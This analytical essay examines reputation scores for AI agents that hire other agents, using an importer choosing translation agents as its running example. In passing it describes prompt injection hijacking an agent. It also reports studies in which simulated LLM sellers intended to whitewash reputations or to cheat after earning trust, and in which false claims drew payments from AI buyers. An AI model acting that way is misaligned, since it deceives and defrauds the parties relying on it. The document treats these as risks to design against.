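At an exposure of $5,000, a working threshold reduces the expected loss per admitted agent from $100 to about $43. Lowering the exposure to $50 then reduces that loss to 43 cents. Even with no threshold, the $50 limit keeps the relying party's total loss to $1,000, compared with $40,000 with a working threshold and no such limit, and it works just as well when the scores are wrong.

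The table leaves out what the relying party gains from honest agents. If a $50 job brings a hundredth of the gain of a $5,000 job, the limit cuts the gains by 99% too. It still protects a relying party that couldn't survive a $5,000 loss, but otherwise it may not be worth having. An exposure limit is most useful when it reduces the possible loss without reducing the value of the job, as when the importer removes confidential prices or pays in stages.

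The threshold prevents 12 thefts but also blocks 49 honest deals, so it is worth using only if an honest deal is worth less to the relying party than 12/49, or about a quarter, of the exposure. For an exposure of $5,000, that limit is about $1,224. The threshold matters most for deals with thin margins. If an honest deal is worth between $43 and $102, dealing with these agents is profitable only with a working threshold.

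### Where the proposals disagree

Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation, a design in which a policy engine uses an agent's record in the relevant type of work to decide which jobs it gets, which data and tools it can use, and how closely others check its results. In their security-audit example, the engine could reject the agent with little expert-checked security experience or require a large deposit from it. The agent with 30 expert-checked audits would post only the standard deposit.

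The best argument for using a score to decide access is that principals have no reason to protect a score that never affects their access or terms. A track record also seems hard to replace for work such as a security audit, because no proof can show that the auditor found every flaw.

Tomašev and colleagues want an agent's authority to grow in stages. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, an agent could have standing permission if it belongs to a known organisation, holds a current safety certificate or has a score above a threshold. For a high-stakes task, it would get access only when needed and only for that task, with human approval where appropriate. If it passed part of the work to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions that part required.

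Tomašev and colleagues favor lighter checks on trusted agents partly because human attention is scarce. People who have to approve too many requests start approving them by habit, and checking trusted agents less leaves more time for the risky ones. Tomašev and colleagues also prefer skill credentials to a general score, so an agent with a signed statement about its legal translations would have a better claim to the importer's contract than one that has translated a thousand product labels.

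Hu and Rong are more sceptical because of how language models fail. Someone can hide instructions in a document and take control of the agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. An agent with an excellent record may therefore misbehave as soon as it opens such a document. For consequential actions, they want reputation combined with proof (such as cryptographic evidence of which program ran), stake (a deposit) and constraint (technical limits on what the agent can do).

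They divide tasks into four tiers:

- For read-only tasks, reputation can influence which agent gets a request but must not decide access.
- For small, reversible payments, a minimum score and a small refundable deposit can lift the caps on newcomers.
- For actions with serious consequences, a score can rank eligible agents but cannot replace proof.
- For critical tasks, such as those where lives are at risk, every protection applies, including human oversight and hard limits that nobody can override.

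Hu and Rong concede that proof can show that an agent followed a policy, but that the policy itself may be harmful.

The three proposals treat high-stakes work similarly. Chishti and colleagues keep the deposit and the expert review, and Tomašev and colleagues want mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions, even when skipping them would save time. Hu and Rong let reputation affect ranking, rate limits and the frequency of secondary checks.

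Researchers disagree mainly about whether a good score can remove a protection. Chishti and colleagues would let it give an agent access to more data and exempt it from the larger deposit. Tomašev and colleagues would let it reduce supervision and, when little is at stake, be enough for access. Hu and Rong would let it reduce random checks, but an agent that wanted more authority would also need stronger credentials, more proof and a larger deposit. Reid and colleagues are more cautious still, advising organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems, and to set exposure limits and conditions for withdrawal in advance.

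The three proposals are based on argument rather than experiments, but we can estimate how long an agent's record must be before it makes sense to drop a check. Suppose the check costs $4 and catches every serious error. It is worth dropping if the chance of a serious error is below $4 divided by the loss that an error would cause. For a $50 loss, the limit is 8%, and 36 jobs without a serious error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below it. For a $5,000 loss, the limit is 0.08%, which takes about 3,700 jobs without a serious error.

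All of those jobs would have to involve the same type of work and the same model, and someone must have checked them. Few agents are likely to have such a record. A shorter record can justify skipping a more expensive check. If a bilingual lawyer charges $150 to read a contract and an error would cost $5,000, about 100 error-free contracts would justify skipping the reading.

So Tomašev and colleagues seem to be right about low-stakes tasks, and Hu and Rong seem to be right about high-stakes tasks that are cheap to check. Chishti and colleagues have a good case when checks are expensive and the agent has a long record of similar work that experts have examined. But this calculation covers only honest mistakes. A principal who plans a single theft on the most valuable job can have a perfect record until then, so no number of past jobs justifies dropping the protections against theft.

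### Two requests

Suppose the importer's purchasing agent needs to get two documents translated. The first is a public product label. The translation fee is $1, and a mistake would cost at most $50 in reprinted stickers. The second is the forty-page supply contract. The fee is $60, but a wrong clause or a leak could cost $5,000.

The purchasing agent should classify each job by the most the importer could lose before it looks at any scores. *ERC-8004* similarly makes security proportional to the value at risk, for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. Every row in the table except the last applies regardless of the score.

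| | Product label | Supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The payment address matches the agent's registration | A third party has verified the principal and its link to the agent, and no serious enforcement event is in force |
| What the agent receives | The text of the label | The contract only, without names and prices where possible, until the deadline |
| Payment | Direct, with a limit of ten labels a day for all unfamiliar agents together | Escrow, with a deposit from the translator |
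| Validation | An automatic format check, and a back-translation of one label in twenty | A back-translation of every clause about money, deadlines or penalties, by an agent on a different model |
| Human approval | Once, for the rule itself | Before the file leaves the importer, and before the importer signs the contract |
| What the score may change | Which agents are eligible, which one gets the job, and whether to check more than one label in twenty | The order of eligible translators, the length of the trial, and how much a bilingual lawyer reads |

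For label translations, the purchasing agent might accept any translator whose score has a lower bound above 0.75 and reserve one label in ten for newcomers so that they can build a record. If every unfamiliar agent were a fake, the importer would lose at most about $500 a day. The random back-translations add 20 cents to the average cost of a label.

The contract needs more preparation, so the purchasing agent first checks who is behind each translator. *IETF's AGTP-TRUST (2026)*, an Internet-Draft, bases an agent's eligibility for financial transactions on this kind of check, not on its score. The agent can verify its identity in one of three ways, such as showing that it controls an organisation's web domain. Control of a domain doesn't show that the organisation is honest or good at Vietnamese, so the importer also needs evidence of past work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests linking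 each claim to something others can check, such as a signed delivery receipt for a completed service or a named validator for a quality check.

The candidates then translate two trial pages from a public contract, so that a dishonest candidate learns nothing confidential. A person at the importer approves the choice before the purchasing agent sends the real file, because nobody can undo a leak.

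The back-translation and the lawyer's reading also have to finish before the escrow's challenge period ends. Tomašev and colleagues propose that work should count as successful unless the client challenges it within a fixed period and posts a deposit to match the translator's. An importer that cannot read Vietnamese could easily miss that deadline.

These checks could cost more than the translation. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety will become a luxury good if only wealthier users can afford strong checks, and they want every user to have a guaranteed minimum level of checking. The importer can easily justify $4 for a back-translation against a possible loss of $5,000. A lawyer's full reading at $150 is harder to justify, and the score can help the importer decide whether to pay for it.

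Suppose all three translators from the directory pass the credential check. The one with 4.6 stars from 900 clients ranks first because its lower bound, 0.88, is the highest. If its record includes about 100 checked contracts by the same model, the lawyer reads only the penalty and termination clauses. Otherwise, the lawyer reads all forty pages. The translator with 4.9 stars from twelve clients ranks second and gets a longer trial. The newcomer is still eligible but gets the longest trial and a full reading.

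If the chosen translator's score drops sharply during the job, the purchasing agent suspends the translator's access to the file and alerts a person at the importer, who looks at the new ratings and decides whether to continue. The deposit stays in escrow until then, since a few fabricated ratings may have caused the drop.

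## What goes wrong when the score decides alone

Suppose the importer gets tired of trial pages and back-translations, and tells its purchasing agent to hire any translator whose score has a lower bound of at least 0.9. Suppose also that every rating is honest, with none of the forgeries found in the ERC-8004 registries. The rule immediately prevents the agent from hiring anyone, because even the best-documented translator in the directory has a lower bound of 0.88.

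### Newcomers who can never start

Under the beta formula, after *n* jobs without a failure, the probability that an agent's true success rate is below 0.9 is 0.9^(*n* + 1). This first drops below 5% when *n* is 28, so a new translator needs 28 flawless jobs to qualify. It can't do those jobs for a client that uses this rule, and if every client uses it, the translator can never build a record.

The requirement is strict even for a translator that finds early work elsewhere. One that succeeds 95% of the time has a 24% chance of completing 28 jobs without a failure. After one failure, it needs 44 successes in 45 jobs. Some distrust of newcomers is reasonable when anyone can take a new name for free, but this rule keeps newcomers waiting indefinitely instead of letting them earn established status.

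*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated freight markets in which language models chose the carriers. Fifty shippers, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each shipper ranked three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. In one of the simulated markets, four carriers started without ratings.

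The newcomers got work anyway. As demand for the favourite carrier grew, its price rose, and price-sensitive shippers tried cheap, unrated carriers. By the end of the 30 days, the newcomers' ratings had come close to their true quality.

This result may not carry over to a strict threshold in a market for software. The shippers could see the unrated carriers and their prices, whereas a threshold would have removed those carriers from the list. The carriers also had limited capacity. The average load was 16 tons, and the largest carrier could move only about 70 tons a day, or roughly four loads. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 shippers asked for the same carrier, so most had to go elsewhere. A popular translation agent can often run more copies of itself, which leaves no overflow for newcomers.

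### Mistaken refusals leave no trace

If the purchasing agent hires a bad translator whose score is too high, the next few jobs may reveal the mistake, so scores that are too high tend to get corrected. Scores that are too low tend to stay that way, because a good translator the agent refuses gets no job and no rating, and no one has a reason to look again.

This can happen even under a mild rule. Suppose the importer requires only an expected success rate of 0.5, which a translator with no history just meets. If the translator fails its first job, its score drops to 0.33 and the importer never hires it again. One in 20 translators with a true success rate of 95% would lose the importer's business this way.

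The importer's own records would also make a bad threshold look good. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, 931 of the 939 admitted agents were honest, but the importer would have no way of knowing that 49 of the 61 refused agents were honest too.

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in 2017. It also describes an older version in medicine, called verification bias. If doctors give a definitive test only to selected patients, they can misjudge how well a cheaper test works. Lenders face the same problem because they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

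Some lenders use "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that this method fills in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from known ones. For example, a scorer could extrapolate by assuming that translators just below 0.9 do about as well as those just above it. That is plausible close to the threshold but becomes a guess further down. Reweighting gives more weight to the few low-scoring agents that were admitted, so that they stand in for the refused ones, which is impossible if a strict rule admitted none.

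*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when outcomes are known only for accepted cases, even if no hidden factor influenced the earlier decisions. The only reliable way to learn how refused agents would perform is to hire some of them.

### Working to the measure

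Honest ratings can still measure the wrong thing, as when the importer rates a translation on punctuality and fluency. Suppose the translator's principal can spend an extra 50 cents per job. A faster model would raise the average rating by 0.1, while a second check of the penalty clauses would change nothing that clients notice. If a lawyer sometimes reads the clauses, the second check may be worth paying for. If the score alone decides who gets hired, the principal will buy the faster model, which raises the translator's score without making its translations more accurate.

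Sellers can gain a lot by appealing to what a buyer's software looks at. In an experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote one product's description to attract AI buyers, with instructions not to invent features. Nothing else about the product changed. On average, its share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. About three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful one added 23.6 points.

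Some evidence also suggests that language models notice the weaknesses of a reputation system without anyone pointing them out. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market where reputation was the only safeguard. The researchers probed the sellers for an intention to exploit five weaknesses and detected an intention to whitewash at a rate of 63.4%. The rate was 23.2% for exploiting differences in the value of sales, such as by earning trust on cheap sales and cheating on expensive ones, and 16.2% for exploiting the delay before bad ratings arrive. These rates measure intentions, so they don't show how often the sellers would cheat.

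### One score for everyone

Suppose 100 importers each have a 5% chance of wrongly refusing an honest translator. If they compute their scores from separate evidence, the translator loses about five of them as customers. If they all get the score from one aggregator (a service that collects records and publishes scores), the translator has a 95% chance of losing none and a 5% chance of losing all 100. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same, but with a shared aggregator, a translator wrongly refused by one importer can't find work with any of the others.

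A shared mistake in the other direction can be expensive. If the aggregator misreads a thief's record, all 100 importers might hire the thief on the same afternoon. If each has $5,000 at risk, they could lose $500,000 before the first complaint lowers the score.

A shared method can be a bad choice even if it is better than what each importer would use alone. Ezaki and colleagues cite a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they all make the same errors, which can lower overall welfare even if the algorithm beats every alternative they have.

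Language models may also make similar choices without sharing an aggregator. In the freight market, shippers running on OpenAI's models sent between 34 and 38 of their 50 first-day requests to one carrier, whether they saw changing ratings, fixed ratings or the carriers' true reliability. Shippers running on the other two companies' models also chose that carrier most often. Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on market concentration, but showing how much room each carrier had left reduced it by a third.

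An aggregator that everyone uses also has power over the agents it scores. Suppose it changes its formula so that older jobs count less, and a translator's lower bound falls from 0.91 to 0.89. That same day, the translator loses every customer that requires at least 0.9, although none of them decided to drop it. In *Ethereum aims to stop rogue AI agents from stealing trust*, Matos warns that whoever runs the best services for indexing and filtering ERC-8004 records could become a new gatekeeper. He adds that if proof of payment becomes proof of credibility, big spenders will look trustworthy.

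Personal scores avoid some of this but can create a different gatekeeper. Ramji and colleagues, whose scores are based on payments, suggest that a new buyer might start from a curated list of approved sellers. One payment is enough to start producing personal scores, so the curator's influence should fade as the buyer gains experience. A new seller that isn't on the list could still miss many first customers.

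### How advice turns into a decision

The score can end up deciding alone even if the importer adopts no strict rule and its written policy still limits the score to ordering eligible translators.

Defaults can undermine this policy without anyone noticing. If the directory hides translators rated below 4.5 unless the user changes a setting, the purchasing agent chooses from a list already filtered by score. The importer may also count the same score several times, for example if the directory filters by it, an escrow service uses it to set the deposit, and the purchasing agent ranks the remaining translators by it. An error in the score can then affect all three steps, so they are not independent checks.

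Time pressure has a similar effect on people. An employee with an hour to approve 60 translators has a minute for each, which is enough to look at a score but not to read a back-translation. If the score has usually been right, the employee may also see little reason to ask for more time.

Automated relying parties may follow the score because their developers built them to. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, an October 2026 study of repeated negotiations between language models, includes an example of this design. After each negotiation, a model counts positive and negative events, and a program turns the counts into trust scores with a version of the beta formula. The agents have instructions to use their scores unchanged, and they carry no other history into the next negotiation. This keeps the experiment clean, but an agent built this way in a real market could not look back at what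 happened to find out that a score was wrong.

The risk grows when agents hire other agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. They worry that in a long chain of delegation, each agent will act as "an unthinking router", so that small misunderstandings spread. The same could happen with scores. The importer's purchasing agent might choose a document service by its score, and the service might choose a translator the same way, without anyone looking at the translator's work. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to be able to recognise ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a person.

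European law has dealt with a similar question about credit scores. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated the score it gave the bank. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The General Data Protection Regulation allows automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in limited circumstances, with safeguards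 such as a right to contest them. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank would usually be unable to give one and the scoring agency would not have to.

The judgment protects only natural persons, so neither a translation agent nor a company that runs one has a right to contest the agent's score. A self-employed translator whose agent has a public score might have a claim if the score counts as personal data, but the Court did not consider such a case. The reasoning is still useful outside the law, because the Court looked at what lenders do with the score rather than at who formally makes the decision. An importer that says its score is advisory can check how often a poor score has led to anything except a refusal.

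### How language-model buyers respond to ratings

Most experimental evidence on reliance comes from shopping. Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Three models made about 3,800 to 4,000 choices each, one per display. The table shows how such changes affect a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

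| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A tenth of a star therefore increased a product's chances by half or more. With GPT-4.1, a seller with that extra tenth could charge 67% more without losing sales. The badge had an even larger effect on two of the models, which suggests that a platform's endorsement could matter more than what clients say.

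The number of reviews, a rough measure of maturity, also affected the models' choices. If their fitted preferences applied to the importer's directory, all three would be more likely to choose the translator with 4.6 stars from 900 clients than the one with 4.9 from twelve, with odds between 1.4 to 1 and 2 to 1. This is a large extrapolation, since the experiment involved toothpaste and washing machines rather than translators, and a 75-fold difference in reviews may be far outside the tested range.

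An agent can rely heavily on ratings and still use them inconsistently. When the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the higher-rated one about 15% of the time, and the older GPT-4o failed 71.7% of the time. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed which row of the page it tended to choose, so a relying party's behaviour can change when a supplier updates the model.

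People seem to be less sensitive to such cues. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials. Each trial offered a pair of similar products, with changes to details such as prices, ratings and promotional messages. When 30 people chose between the same products, a higher rating made them 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and a promotional message 9.9 points. Across all the cues tested, the largest effect on the models was more than 90 points. A model could show such a large effect if it used the rating to break ties between products it otherwise ranks equally. That is a sensible way to use a rating, but a small error in the rating could then change the choice.

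Instructions only partly correct an agent's reliance on ratings. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), GPT-4.1-Nano chose between Amazon sellers and tended to favour high ratings. When the researchers told it to prioritise price, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

Agents may also ignore quality altogether. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, agents ordered from simulated restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, so businesses gained more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. In another test, some businesses made false claims, such as having 50,000 satisfied customers. These claims hardly affected the strongest models, but they drew extra payments from GPT-4o and two smaller open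 models. The market had no ratings earned from past sales, so the test doesn't show how agents would use a reputation score.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may weigh ratings differently. The experiments also concern products and businesses rather than agents for hire. They are good evidence that a rating can strongly affect a model's choice, but the size of the effect depends so much on the model, the page and the instructions that each relying party has to measure it for its own setup.

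### What reputation does for cooperation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reputation makes agents treat each other better. In its system, RepuNet, language-model agents form opinions of one another, gossip and decide whom to deal with again. The experiments placed 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in three situations where selfish behaviour brings short-term gains, with five runs of each.

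| Cooperation at the end | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving programme | Investing with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues compared agents that had reputations with agents that didn't, so the differences, though very large, are not evidence about over-reliance. They did not test whether agents would abandon an honest agent that had been given an undeserved bad reputation. Agents with low reputations did become isolated, which protects the others when the reputations are accurate but also hides any mistakes. Gossip was supposed to keep reputations up to date after agents stopped meeting, but agents can't gossip about the new behaviour of an agent that none of them deals with.

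Other studies find weaker effects. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that RepuNet relies on some agents being altruistic from the start. In *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation between language models, reputation worked much less well than having the same agents meet repeatedly. A reputation system needs agents to favor those that have cooperated before, but the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

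Reputation can also improve some kinds of conduct and worsen others. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates experts who, like mechanics, know better than their customers what service the customers need. Among experts designed to care about overall welfare, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate service but increased unnecessary service. Repeated dealings generally did little to keep the experts honest, because the customers, also language models, did not enforce honesty. Unlike a buyer that follows a score blindly, these customers did too little with what they knew.

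### Testing whether the score decides

The simplest test is to change only the score and count how many decisions change. The importer can take 100 past decisions, lower the translator's score from 0.95 to 0.70 in each file, and run the purchasing agent again. It should also rerun the original files, because language models can give different answers to the same input. A third run should keep the score at 0.95 but add a back-translation with a serious error. The numbers here are invented to show how to read the results.

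| What changes in the file | Label decisions that flip | Contract decisions that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Score falls to 0.70 | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Score stays at 0.95, but the back-translation shows a serious error | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A high number in the second row is acceptable for labels, because the importer wants its purchasing agent to choose label translators by score. For contracts, though, the agent hired the translator in most cases despite strong evidence of bad work, so the importer is paying for back-translations that hardly affect the decision.

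The test is easy to run on software, and the importer should repeat it after every model update. A person would notice the same file coming back with a different score, so to test people, the importer would have to give similar files to different reviewers or slip a few test cases into their normal work.

For people, a log of overrides is more practical. Each entry should record the score's recommendation, the person's decision and the reason for it. If nobody overrides the score in 300 decisions, the true override rate is probably below 1%. The score may be excellent, the cases may have been easy, or people may not be checking. The importer can test whether they are checking by adding a few files with a high score and an obvious problem, such as a translation with a missing page.

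### Letting in evidence the score would exclude

The remedy for missing evidence is to admit a few low-scoring agents at random and limit how much they can steal. Suppose the importer gives a $50 job to each of 20 of the 61 refused agents from the earlier example. On average, about 16 of them are honest and 4 are malicious, so the trial costs about $200 in thefts. If 16 of the 20 are honest, the importer can be 95% confident that between 56% and 94% of all the refused agents are honest, which would mean that most of its refusals were mistakes.

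The purchasing agent has to choose the 20 at random, because if it picks the most promising ones, their results would reveal little about the other 41. With a random draw, each trial represents about three refused agents, so the results can be reweighted, which was impossible under a strict rule. A principal could still register hundreds of identities to win more of the draws, so the importer should fix the total budget in advance. A small trial also can't show what an agent would do with $5,000 at stake.

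*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) considers a similar idea for job applicants, comparing an algorithm that deliberately explores with conventional screening. The comparison still has a selective labels problem, because it uses a firm's existing records, which show outcomes only for the people the firm interviewed. A network that starts random trials early can evaluate its rules more easily later.

Trials also give newcomers a way in, but it can be slow. If the importer reserves one of its ten daily labels for newcomers, and ten newcomers are waiting, each gets a job every ten days and needs 280 days to complete 28. If 20 importers did the same and shared their ratings, those 28 jobs would take 14 days.

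Using more than one aggregator reduces the damage from any one mistake, but the result depends on how the importer combines them. The table assumes that each aggregator wrongly refuses 5% of honest agents and admits 40% of malicious ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Honest agents refused | Malicious agents admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One aggregator | 5% | 40% |
| Two, and both must approve | 9.75% | 16% |
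| Two, and either can approve | 0.25% | 64% |
| Three, and a majority must approve | 0.7% | 35% |

A majority vote of three aggregators is better than one aggregator on both counts. But if all three make the same errors, the figures go back to 5% and 40%, and the importer pays three times for the same information. Aggregators that read the same ERC-8004 records are likely to share many errors, so the importer would do better to combine one that uses client ratings with one that uses payments or checked work. A human check is most likely to be worth the money when the two disagree.

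Evidence from the current job should also be able to outweigh an agent's record. In Zhang and colleagues' example for MiniRep, ten agents work on a mathematics problem. Seven give the right answer, and three malicious agents with excellent records give the same wrong one. If past performance alone determines each vote's weight, the three can outvote the seven. MiniRep's checks on each answer are meant to prevent this.

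### The case for a fixed rule

The main objection to this is that discretion has its own problems. Having a person read a back-translation takes longer than having a program compare two numbers, and costs more than many jobs are worth. Two people may disagree about the same translator, or favour one they already know. With a fixed threshold, equal records are treated equally, principals know what they have to achieve, and decisions are easy to audit.

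A language model can exercise this discretion more cheaply, but not necessarily more consistently. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product placed near the middle of the top row as the same product placed in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much. A plain threshold on the score would at least not be affected by position.

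This is a good argument against vague discretion but not against using more evidence, because most of the remedies can also be fixed rules. The importer could admit 5% of refused agents at random, require a lawyer whenever two aggregators differ by more than 0.1, and reject any contract translation with a serious error, whatever the translator's score. These rules are as predictable as a single threshold, though they cost more.

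The override log can show whether human judgement is worth paying for. If translators hired despite low scores do no better than the scores predicted, the importer should stop paying people to make those overrides. The opposite kind of override is harder to judge, because when a person rejects a high-scoring translator, nobody finds out how the job would have gone. The importer should therefore give a few of those rejected translators a small job as well.
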